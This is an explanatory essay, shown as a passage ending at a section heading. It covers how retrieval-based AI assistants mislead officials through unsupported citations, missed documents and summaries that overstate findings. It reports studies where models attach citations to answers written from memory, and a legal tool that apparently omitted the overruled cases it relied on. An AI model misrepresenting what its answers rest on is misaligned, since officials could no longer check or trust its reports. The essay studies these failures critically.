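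LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", which Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. One answer named a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because readers can find them only by reading the source.

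Those products are more than two years old, so their error rates shouldn't be read as current. Even then, retrieval helped. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review in the online legal research journal LLRX, reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it worked without documents. The review also finds that models have improved fairly consistently from one generation to the next.

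Newer measurements show that models still often cite relevant documents that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports from web searches, fetched every cited page, and had a language model judge whether the page supported the sentence. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject. The share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. An official who checked only that each link opened on a relevant page would have accepted most of the unsupported claims.

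These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the citation wasn't meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim whose support was uncertain. But neither choice easily explains why support fell when Onweller and colleagues let two models search more. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, support dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links and relevance held steady above 92%. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different sources when they have more sources to combine. If that also happens in archives, an agent that reads widely could find the 2019 follow-up and then attribute its finding to the 2014 evaluation.

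### Answers from memory with a citation attached

Establishing whether the model relied on the document is much harder, because the answer looks the same either way. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, introduced the terms now used for this problem. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement. They call it "post-rationalizing" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees. Their use of "faithful" is confusing because the faithfulness scores of retrieval systems count supported claims, which is closer to what Wallat and colleagues call correctness. "Reliance" is a clearer name for the causal part.

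Their experiment used Command R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers. The researchers took a few words from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted them at the end of a document that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the pasted words. Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document that the model had previously left uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

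Those numbers are often quoted as "up to 57% of citations are unfaithful", which overstates the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the pasted words. When the doctored document was one the model had already cited for something else, the model cited it somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. But it cited the same document every time in the control run, so a simple count can mislead badly. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% is hard to interpret. The problem doesn't arise for relevant documents that the model hadn't cited. For these, Khan and Bhuyan found that 9% to 15% of citations moved to the document with the pasted words on Wikipedia questions, and 3% on questions about other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly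 cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that Ledger played the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the citation moved to that summary.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, offer a possible explanation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and swapped parts of its internal activity between the two runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document, and partly bypassed the process that produced the answer. If larger models work the same way, an assistant asked about "the job-training programme" will tend to cite documents that name the programme, wherever the 4% came from.

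Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured reliance more directly. They took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a year, and changed it throughout the passages. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had answered from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

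The share of claims that come from the model's memory depends on how large the change to the document is. When Abbas and colleagues moved a year by two to five years, the share for Qwen2.5-7B was 4.6%, and when they moved it by more than a century, it was 16.3%. The share also depends on what the model already knows. For the same model, it was 13.2% when the model could produce the number without any documents and 2.9% when it could not. This is fairly reassuring for internal papers, which a model has probably never seen. The risk is greater for a famous report that newspapers covered widely, perhaps with the wrong figure.

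Abbas and colleagues conclude that automatic support checks inherently cannot detect answers from memory, because the model picks a passage that agrees with what it has already written. That is right in ordinary use, where the document and the model's memory usually agree, but it fits their own test less well. They had removed the true number from every passage, so the cited passage never contained the number in the answer, and the checking software still did no better than chance. A person comparing the number in the answer with the one in the passage would have caught every case. The software they used seems to be poor at detecting that numbers differ, which is a separate weakness and probably easier to fix.

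Reliance on the document seems mostly not to matter for a single answer with a correct citation, since a reader who opens page 31 and finds the 4% can trust the claim, but it matters when the document changes. Suppose the ministry found an error in 2015 and reissued the evaluation with a gain of 3%. A model that relies on the document will now answer 3%, while one that relies on memory will still answer 4% and cite the new edition. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model handled such conflicts in a way an official could use. It gave both the number in the passage and the number from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong.

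None of these experiments tested the large commercial models that most policy bodies use. The closest thing to a test of a working product is a very small one by Ozturk and Aydiner. After they changed a value in a source, their system gave the new value in all five cases they tried.

### Drafts, staff views and overruled findings

A citation can pass all three checks and still mislead because the document has the wrong status. Suppose a draft of the 2014 evaluation put the gain at 6%, before the evaluators corrected a coding error. The draft exists, it supports "6%", and the model took the figure from it. The passages in the draft and the final version differ by one digit, so the embedding model will give them almost the same vector and the search will rank them almost equally. Unless each passage is labeled "draft" or "final", the model has no good basis for choosing between them.

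Attribution inside an institution raises a similar problem. Suppose the ministry's evaluation unit advised keeping the programme in cities, but its board decided to expand it nationwide. "The ministry recommended keeping the programme in cities" would then attribute the staff's view to the ministry, which had decided the opposite. This could easily become a common error at a central bank or an international agency, where staff papers and board decisions are often stored in the same archive.

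The legal study is useful here too because courts have the same structure. Westlaw's tool reported a defendant's announced policy as the court's own position. In another answer, it presented a three-judge panel's view as that of the full appeals court, which had overruled the panel. It also described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a federal question, which is impossible.

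Magesh and colleagues also found tools presenting overruled cases as current law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching vehicles as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. In a trial run before the main study, it gave the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was still valid and had a positive status symbol in the database, but the tool had relied on that case's description of *Casey*. The equivalent in the ministry would be a 2016 employment strategy, still in force, that quotes the 4% gain and predates the follow-up.

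Some of Westlaw's answers relied on overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the answer first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a warning flag. If they are right, a measure meant to keep bad law out of the citations made the claims most likely to be false harder to check, because readers could not see which cases those claims relied on.

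These are single examples from 2024 products, so they are better evidence of how the error happens than of how often. They are still worrying for policy bodies, because legal publishers pay editors to mark which cases remain valid, and the tools went wrong even with those marks available. Few ministries have anything comparable for their own evaluations. Auditors may still need superseded documents, so instead of deleting them from the index, it is probably better to keep every version and attach to each passage its date, its status and a link to whatever replaced it. Even that wouldn't catch the outdated figure in the 2016 strategy, because the document itself is current.

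### Keeping the answer and the passages behind it

Provenance also includes which briefings or decisions use an assistant's answer. In the US, whether an agency must keep an answer depends on whether the answer is a federal record. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how to decide. The National Archives sent it to agencies on August 21, 2026, with a covering *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (2026).

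Whether material from an AI tool is a record depends on whether staff use it in official business, rely on it in a decision, circulate it, or build it into the agency's systems, and on whether the agency has to keep it for legal or business reasons. Using the tool doesn't create a record by itself. Prompts and answers are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official work. Answers that nobody acts on probably aren't records, and neither are logs that an employee keeps only as a reminder. Text that is only on a supplier's platform, such as ChatGPT, doesn't necessarily count as something the agency has received.

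If the ministry were a US agency, an official who asked about the job-training programme, read the answer and closed the window would probably not have created a record. If the official saved the answer and used it to write a briefing for the minister, both the answer and the briefing would probably be records. But the answer might count as an "intermediary" record, one used to make a later record, and the agency could then destroy it as soon as the briefing existed. The agency could also destroy "transitory" records, which it needs for less than 180 days and which have no legal or financial purpose, once it no longer needed them.

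So in 2036 the archive might hold the 2014 evaluation and the 2026 briefing, with nothing to connect them. If the briefing left out the dissent, nobody could tell whether the official dropped it, the model dropped it, or the search never found it. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. The guidance covers prompts, answers, logs and copies of records used for training, but it doesn't mention the passages that a search returns. An agency could treat those passages as part of the log, and the National Archives leaves such judgments to each agency. It does give one example that points towards keeping more. An agency may require staff who answer freedom-of-information requests to save the prompts they used to search for records, in case they later have to prove how they searched.

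The lighter approach has reasonable arguments in its favor. Archives never kept officials' rough notes or lists of the files they had consulted, and staff who know that every question will be on file may ask fewer. Storage isn't much of an obstacle to keeping more, though. Ten passages of 300 words take up about 20 kilobytes, so the passages behind a million answers would fill about 20 gigabytes, less than an ordinary phone holds.

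The comparison with rough notes has a weakness, though. A historian can reread a paper file to see what an official could have learned from it. An assistant's answer is much harder to recreate, because the index, the model and the instructions all change. Even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently. Ozturk and Aydiner cite an experiment in which a model received the same prompt 1,000 times, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and produced 80 different answers. An institution can later explain an answer that reached a minister only if it saved the answer and its source passages at the time.

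## Selective retrieval: what the search leaves out

An institution can use saved passages to explain an answer later, but they don't include anything the search missed. Selective retrieval occurs when a search returns an unrepresentative part of the record. Some findings never reach the index because nobody wrote them down, or because the documents weren't kept, digitized or cleared for inclusion. Other documents are in the index, but the search ranks them too low to pass them to the model. Better software can improve the ranking, but it can't find a document that was never indexed, such as a 2019 follow-up that exists only on paper.

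### Finding half of the evidence

Two fractions measure what a search returns:

precision = relevant passages returned ÷ all passages returned

recall = relevant passages returned ÷ all relevant passages in the index

Suppose the ministry's index holds eight passages on whether the job-training programme worked. The search returns five passages, four of them relevant and one about enrolment, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8 and recall is 4/8 = 0.5. The four relevant passages might all come from the 2014 chapter on earnings, while the four it missed might be the dissent, the restriction to cities and two passages from the 2019 follow-up, which found that the effect had faded. If the model repeats the four retrieved passages correctly, its answer scores 1.0 for faithfulness, and the minister may expand the programme without seeing the later results.

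An official can judge precision by reading the five retrieved passages, but only someone who already knows about all eight relevant ones can measure recall. The limit of five passages caps recall at 5/8 (0.625), however good the search is.

Leaving out half the evidence does more harm when a search does it than when it happens at random, because a search picks the passages most similar to the question. Four passages drawn at random from the eight would leave out both follow-up passages about fading 15 times in 70, or about 21% of the time. When an official asks about a gain in earnings, the search probably leaves them out more often than that.

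Recall also counts only the relevant passages that are in the index. If nobody had loaded the follow-up, the index would hold only six relevant passages, and the same four results would give a higher recall, 0.67, even though the archive was less complete.

### What the European Parliament put in its index

The European Parliament's archive assistant, "Ask the EP Archives" or Archibot, went public in October 2024. Davies (2024), in *European Parliament launches new AI tool ‘Archibot’ for archives*, reported that it would open over two million official documents, going back to 1952, to researchers, policymakers and the public. It runs on Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* gives the number of documents as 2.1 million and claims an 80% reduction in search and analysis time. The page doesn't explain how the time was measured,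 on which tasks, or against what baseline. Searches could also take less time because they miss relevant documents.

The European Parliament archive's annual report, the *2024 Jahresbericht*, describes an assistant that covers only part of the archive. The archive holds about 5 million items, and readers can see more than 3.2 million of them, from 1952 to 2004, on a public dashboard. They have to go to Luxembourg for the rest, if those items are open to the public at all. The assistant covers 1952 to 1994, probably ending there because EU institutions generally open their archives after 30 years. Instructions on the assistant's page have also mentioned debates from 1999 to 2004.

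Those dates leave a gap that includes December 1998, when the Parliament refused to sign off the European Commission's 1996 budget. The Commission resigned three months later. A user who asks how the Parliament has used its budget powers would get an answer from an index with nothing from that month.

It is also unclear how many documents the assistant searches. *Revolutionizing Historical Research*, the University of Luxembourg's notice for a talk by the archive's staff, refers to "thousands of legislative documents". At launch the tool reportedly drew on 75,000 quality-checked files out of 1.5 million, or 5%. These figures may count different things, such as files, documents or everything on the dashboard. But if a search finds nothing on a subject, a user can't tell whether the Parliament never discussed it or the archive never loaded the documents.

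Documents reach the index slowly. *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (Delepine, 2025), by the head of the European Parliament's Archives Unit, explains that archivists process a whole fonds (the records that one office or person produced) before uploading its documents. In 2024 the unit processed 54.4 metres of paper files, up from 42.5 metres in the Parliament's *2023 annual report*, but it received 196 metres, more than three times as much. The 2024 intake may have been unusually large because a parliamentary term was ending.

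Whether some records reach the archive depends on luck or goodwill. During the pandemic, the unit stopped taking in paper files until July 2021. Only 33 former members have given the archive all or some of their private papers. The online collection is strongest on legislative documents, which show what the Parliament formally asked and adopted. A historian who wants to know why a compromise happened would probably learn more from private papers and office files.

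### Thirty questions in French

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organization, obtained the Parliament's test records through an access request and published its criticism in *How not to deploy generative AI* (April 2025). According to ICCL, the Parliament tried thirty questions, all in French, on Claude and on Amazon's rival model Titan, and considered no alternative to language models. The documentation named researchers, archivists and historians as the intended users, but the Parliament opened the tool to everyone. ICCL also objects that there was no risk assessment or data protection impact assessment.

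ICCL's best-known example is weaker than it looks. ICCL accuses Claude of misidentifying the first president of the European Commission, but the answer it quotes, "Robert Schuman 7", was given for the first president of the European Parliament. Schuman would be wrong for the Commission, whose first president was Walter Hallstein. He is at least a defensible answer for the Parliament, since he presided over its predecessor from 1958, after Paul-Henri Spaak had led an earlier assembly in 1952. ICCL suggests that the "7" comes from the address of a Brussels café, but it could also be a citation number, since the current system passes up to eight results to the model.

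The complaint about testing is stronger. Even if a model answered all thirty questions correctly, its true error rate on similar questions could plausibly be as high as 10%. A question about a first president can also be answered from one good passage, so it doesn't test whether the search overlooks contrary evidence. For that, the Parliament would have needed questions for which an archivist had already listed the relevant documents, including some that disagree.

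The notes on Titan, which ICCL released as *EP Archibot Titan Assessment* (2025), record that testers asked what the "great contribution" of Altiero Spinelli, an Italian federalist, had been to building Europe. Their prompt told the model to add the search results to its own knowledge and write an extensive report. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the search found anything, because Spinelli is famous enough for a model to know about him without an archive.

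Delepine's article appeared after the criticism and doesn't mention it. Delepine claims that retrieval grounds the answers in archival sources, "avoiding the hallucination problem". That claim is too strong, given how often Magesh and colleagues found legal tools of the same general design hallucinating. Grounding answers in sources also doesn't prevent omissions.

The tool seems to have changed little in public, and the European Parliament's archive homepage still offered it in August 2026. The larger change is elsewhere in the institution. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reported in July that the Parliament was building EPGenAI Hub, which gives members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. A newer model might write better answers from the archive, but the index would still have the same gaps.

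### Whether an archive can speak

When the assistant launched, the Parliament announced that its historical archives "now speak directly to citizens". Its homepage still invites people to "chat directly with the Archive's documents". Historians and archivists objected to this kind of language long before language models existed. A digitised archive holds only what somebody wrote for a purpose, an office decided to keep and later staff decided to scan. Scanning can lose a change of handwriting or a note in the margin. The assistant then selects a few passages and interprets them, so its answer is one reading of a small part of the collection, even though it appears to represent the whole.

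On this argument, the greater danger is that users will wrongly think they have consulted the archive, rather than that they will believe a false sentence. One admirer on LinkedIn welcomed the Parliament's tool because history was now available "not filtered, not opinionated". That is a single comment, but it shows the misunderstanding that the historians predict.

Catalogues and human archivists filter too, and plenty of people misread archives before 2024. But readers can see from a catalogue's list how much they haven't opened, and they can't tell this from a language model's finished paragraph.

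The objection is strongest for broad questions, such as "What was the Maastricht Treaty?", which the Parliament has suggested asking. The treaty took effect in November 1993 and the index stops in 1994, so an answer from these documents would reflect how the Parliament saw the treaty before the euro existed. The objection is much weaker for a question like what the Parliament's draft treaty of 1984 proposed, because a reader can check the answer in the text. Labeling the output "summary of eight documents" instead of "answer" would be easy and would make responses to broad questions less misleading.

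### How a search passes over relevant text

Each step of the Archibot search that Delepine describes can lose relevant material. The software cuts documents into overlapping pieces of about 300 tokens (roughly 225 words) and turns each piece into a vector of 1,024 numbers. For every question, it takes the 10 best results from a keyword search and the 20 best from a vector search. A re-ranker then scores these 30 results again, and the software keeps at most eight.

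Cutting documents into pieces separates findings from their caveats. If the 4% gain is on page 31 of the ministry's evaluation and the restriction to cities is in the chapter on limitations, they end up in different pieces. Overlap between pieces helps only when the two are almost next to each other. The piece with the caveat might read "These estimates should not be generalized beyond the urban sites", without the words "training" or "earnings", so neither kind of search has much to match.

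Vector similarity tends to favour short passages on a single subject. Suppose, for simplicity, that a passage's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors. A question about earnings has the vector (1, 0), and so does a one-line press release announcing the earnings gain, so the press release scores 1.0. In a longer passage, a quarter of the text is about earnings and the rest is about enrolment, which has the vector (0, 1). The passage's average is (0.25, 0.75), and its similarity to the question is about 0.32. It may contain better evidence on earnings, but the text about enrolment lowers its score. Real embedding models don't simply average sentences, but they do have to compress a whole passage into one vector.

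Geometry also limits which passages a vector search can return together. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and eight passages point in eight different directions around a circle. The two passages closest to any question are always neighbours on the circle. Only eight of the 28 possible pairs are neighbours, so no question can return any of the other 20 pairs as the top two results. If the 2014 finding and the 2019 follow-up aren't neighbours, no wording of the question will return both as the top two. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the limit is far looser and may rarely matter in an ordinary archive. A keyword search in effect has a separate dimension for every word, which is one reason to run it alongside a vector search.

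Some search models keep a vector for each word instead, but they can still match too literally. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, used one called ColBERT on 947 AI policy documents. It compares a question q with a passage p by this rule:

S(q, p) = Σₜ maxₛ sim(uₜ, vₛ)

The software compares words as vectors. For each word in the question, it finds the most similar word in the passage, then adds up these similarities to score the passage. One test question asked about pilot programmes run by organizations "other than" major governmental bodies, but the first three results all came from a US presidential executive order. The scoring rule helps explain this, because "governmental" raises the score of any passage about government and the formula has no term that lets "other than" lower it. In another case, a question about Virginia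 brought up a bill from West Virginia.

The last step cuts the results to a fixed number. Eight pieces come to about 1,800 words, a tiny fraction of what current models can read. In 2024 the Parliament's archivists answered 227 requests with 3,101 documents, about 14 per request. The comparison is rough because some requests contained several questions, but the archivists sent whole documents, while the assistant works from fragments.

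Archibot also drops any result that scores less than 40% of the top score. Suppose the dissent scores 0.30. If the best passage scores 0.60, the threshold is 0.24 and the dissent stays. If somebody adds a press release that matches the question almost word for word and scores 0.95, the threshold rises to 0.38 and Archibot drops the dissent, although neither the dissent nor the question has changed.

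A search for the nearest passages returns something even when the index holds nothing relevant. Mathur and colleagues asked about the public sector's role in AI adoption in South Korea, on which their collection had no documents. The search returned passages about the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model presented them as South Korean policy. When they asked about the US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which was also missing, the search returned acts from earlier years, and some versions of the system labelled the old provisions as fiscal 2026. A threshold set relative to the best score wouldn't prevent this, because the best-scoring passage always passes, even if it is irrelevant.

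### Questions that bring their own evidence

How an official words a question affects what the search returns. Suppose, in another simplified example, that two numbers represent each text. The first measures how much the text concerns gains in earnings, and the second measures how much it concerns those gains fading. The 2014 finding is (0.96, 0.28) and the 2019 follow-up is (0.28, 0.96).

| Question | Vector | Score of the 2014 finding | Score of the 2019 follow-up |
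|---|---|---|---|
| How did the programme raise earnings? | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Did the gain in earnings last? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If the re-ranker gave the same scores, Archibot's threshold for the first question would be 0.38, and the follow-up would drop out. For the second question, both would stay. An official who already believes in the programme is more likely to ask the first question, and will receive a correct and well-cited answer that supports that belief. This can happen even if the model flatters no one and reports every passage it receives exactly as written.

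An answer can also repeat a false premise in the question. Mathur and colleagues asked their system to compare Turkey's national AI strategy with the EU's AI Act "in terms of risk-tiering", the sorting of AI systems by how dangerous they are. The system began its answer by writing that both used risk tiers, but further down it wrote that the Turkish strategy doesn't explicitly mention them. A policy expert who reviewed the answer noticed the contradiction, but an official who read only the first sentence would have been misinformed about Turkey's strategy.

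The Parliament's test question about Spinelli's "great contribution" has the same fault. Titan's answer opened by calling Spinelli's role crucial. Most historians would agree, but a test made of such questions can't show whether the wording steered the answer. The testers could have asked what Spinelli's critics in the Parliament had argued, and checked whether the search found their speeches.

These examples come from a small open model and a model that the Parliament didn't choose. Stronger models are probably better at detecting a false premise in the passages they receive, but they can't detect a follow-up that the search didn't retrieve. That omission depends only on the question and the search.

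### Two tests on policy documents

The results of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether better searching helps. In *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, Maharjan and Yadav (2026) tested systems on ten questions about policy guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Their basic system gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, the three passages whose vectors were most similar to the question's. The improved system fetched ten passages and passed on the three that a re-ranker scored highest.

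For Question 8, about laws on reporting infectious diseases, the answer scored 0.00 for both faithfulness and relevance with basic retrieval, but 0.80 and 0.67 with re-ranking. Maharjan and Yadav take the zeros as a sign that the vector search had found entirely irrelevant text. That can't be quite right if re-ranking improved the answer, because the re-ranker chose from the first ten results of the same kind of search. The useful passages were most likely ranked fourth to tenth. Re-ranking can move such passages up, but it can't recover any that the search ranked below tenth.

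The paper reports that re-ranking raised average faithfulness from 0.621 to 0.797, but its ten faithfulness scores for the improved system average 0.70. The basic system's relevance scores average 0.797, so the two averages were apparently swapped. With the corrected figure, nearly all of the gain comes from question 8. Re-ranking raised faithfulness on three other questions by a total of 0.83 and lowered it on three more by a total of 0.84, including a drop from 0.71 to 0.29 on question 7. A policy body that adopted re-ranking on this evidence should expect it to greatly improve an occasional answer and make some others worse.

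Mathur and colleagues ran a larger test, with 300 questions drawn from expert commentary on AI policy. They trained ColBERT on examples from their own collection and checked the search separately on 50 questions. Training improved the top-ranked results. Mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage over all questions, rose from 0.64 to 0.75 for the best version. Recall in the first five results rose from 0.22 to as much as 0.30.

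Training the search didn't improve the answers. With the ordinary Mistral model, accuracy was 0.605 with the untrained search and 0.580 with the trained one, about the same as with no documents (0.581). When the researchers also trained the model on human preferences, accuracy was 0.601 with the untrained search and 0.559 with the trained one. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

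Part of the explanation is that the trained versions had lower recall. The system passed 20 passages to the model, and at that depth the researchers measured a recall of 0.59 for the untrained search and 0.48 to 0.51 for the trained versions. Training moved the first relevant passage higher in the results but pushed others further down, so the search improved on the usual headline measure while supplying the model with fewer of the relevant passages. The comparison somewhat favours the untrained search, because the researchers looked for relevant passages only among its first 50 results. True recall may also be lower for every version, since nobody counted relevant passages outside those 50.

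The search is only part of the explanation. Some questions concerned laws that weren't in the collection. If 30 of 100 questions have no answer in the index, a better search can help with at most 70, and it can make the answers to the other 30 worse by returning passages that look more convincing. Mathur and colleagues found this in several cases, where stronger retrieval led to more confident false answers. The model also failed to use the passages properly in the South Korea case.

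Both results can therefore be true. Re-ranking corrected the answer to question 8 because the right text had ranked just below the cutoff. In the AI policy test, many failures had other causes, and an average over 300 questions would hide a few corrected answers anyway. When an assistant gives a bad answer, it makes sense to check whether the missing document is in the index, and then whether it is in the search results, before deciding what to repair.

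GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 in the same test without documents or web access, well above every system that searched. This is a good reason not to judge retrieval by a 7-billion-parameter model alone. The result is less reassuring for a ministry, because the test covered public laws that experts had written about online, and no model has learned the ministry's unpublished dissent in training.

### Searching more than once

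An agent that searches repeatedly can fix several of these faults because it isn't limited to one set of five or eight passages. After it finds the 4%, it can search for "2014 evaluation limitations" or open the whole report and read the chapter that the software left out. It can also search for evidence against its first answer, which is the most direct remedy for a loaded question.

Repeated searches help more when they differ from one another. If each search had an independent 50% chance of finding the follow-up, three searches would find it 87.5% of the time. But three rewordings of "How did the programme raise earnings?" will return mostly the same passages, so the chance will stay near 50%. An agent also has to decide when to stop searching. A one-sided search produces passages that agree with each other, and the agent may take that agreement as a good reason to stop.

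Letting models choose and reread passages helped in *MuninAI*, but Onweller and colleagues found that citations became less reliable as agents searched more. An official should therefore still check which report each finding comes from.

An agent can't find what isn't in the index, no matter how many searches it runs. With access to other collections, it might find a follow-up mentioned, for instance in a budget document, and could then tell the official to ask the records office. With only the ministry's index, it can correctly report that it found no later evidence, and the official may well take that to mean that none exists.

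## What a single summary loses

Suppose the search has worked perfectly and the prompt contains the whole 2014 evaluation, all 40,000 words of it. An official asks for a one-page summary. The model has to leave out nearly everything, so an omission isn't a fault in itself. Summarization drift begins when the shorter version changes the meaning, strength or scope of a finding. It can take at least five forms:

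| Form | The 2014 evaluation | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped caveat | "Two years after the training, participants earned 4% more than the comparison group." | "Participants earned 4% more than the comparison group." |
| Widened scope | "The effect appeared only at the urban sites." | "The effect appeared at the programme's sites." |
| Raised certainty | "We have medium confidence that the programme caused the gain." | "The evaluation showed that the programme caused the gain." |
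| Lost dissent | "One of us considers the comparison group unsuitable and does not endorse the estimate." | "The evaluators endorsed the estimate." |
| Shifted tone | "We advise strongly against extending the programme to rural areas on this evidence." | "Rural areas would benefit from further study." |

The summary's five sentences contain no wrong numbers, so an official who checked only the figures would accept them all. The forms also overlap, since dropping "two years after the training" extends the claim to every later year, including 2019, when the effect had faded.

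### Claims broader than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three changes of wording: turning a result about particular people into a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. In the ministry's case, "participants earned 4% more" would become "training raises earnings", and then "the ministry should offer training".

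According to one abstract, two stated doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. Its summary left out the doses and the 26 weeks, much as a summary of the 2014 evaluation might leave out the two-year horizon.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the models were simply asked for a summary, 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Peters and Chin-Yee put LLaMA's tendency to draw such conclusions at 39 times that of the abstracts, but that figure is an odds ratio. By simple counts, its summaries were about four and a half times as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion.

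Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude for this work because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but it only narrowly missed the usual threshold.

The measure is also rather crude. In one of the paper's examples, the main change from the abstract is from "was associated" to "is associated", which would mislead few readers. But random rewording would narrow claims about as often as it broadened them, whereas 48 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries introduced a broad conclusion and only 3 removed one.

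Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The number of summaries with such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, though it fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation. Santillana's instruction to leave nothing out backfired in a similar way.

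Newer models have the same fault. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, examined them on a harder task, writing a report from many documents. They call a claim "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the claim is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. One model collected the evidence for each claim from the cited documents, another collected the evidence against it, and a judge scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. They treated claims that scored 3 or more as likely to mislead.

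On the largest of four question sets, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with the judge on only 62% of the claims it had scored that high. The ranking also differs from the one in 2025, when Claude models stayed closest to their sources. The tasks are different, but a policy body probably shouldn't choose a supplier based on an old comparison.

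Part of the cause is that agents often don't open the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts of about 585 characters, which can include a finding but leave out its caveats.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone achieved much less. These instructions may have helped where the accuracy prompt had backfired because they were more specific or because the models were newer. No experiment has separated these two explanations. Officials can apply this finding by supplying the whole evaluation and asking explicitly for its limits.

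### Compared with human summaries

People exaggerate research too, so the rate for models means little without a human rate to compare it with. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 76% of the models' would have, which is roughly double the experts' rate rather than five times it.

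The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models that had done best on abstracts. The human writers were also unusually strong, since they were specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office might have done much worse. In the ministry, the nearest equivalent to a *Journal Watch* writer is a member of the evaluation unit, but if a model didn't write the summary, a junior official with an hour to spare might. Nobody has compared models with such officials.

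The best-known comparison of human and AI summaries inside a government is an Australian trial, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Meta's Llama2-70B for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. The model and ASIC's staff each summarized public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Five ASIC employees scored the summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. The staff's summaries received 61 points out of 75 and the model's received 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024).

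The assessors complained that the model missed key points and made odd choices about what to highlight. They expected it to create extra work, because someone would have to check its output against the submissions. The trial report, as quoted in Riotact (2024), listed the model's limited grasp of nuance and context among its most significant problems. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told a Senate committee that the summaries were "bland" rather than misleading, but Amazon's draft report found misleading information in some of them.

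The trial is weak evidence about current models. The testers spent only one week adjusting a model that was already becoming outdated, and three of the five assessors later said they had suspected an AI trial, which could have affected their scores. Its design is still worth copying because the assessors knew the subject and compared the model with the people it might have replaced, rather than with a perfect summary.

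### Who disappears from a debate

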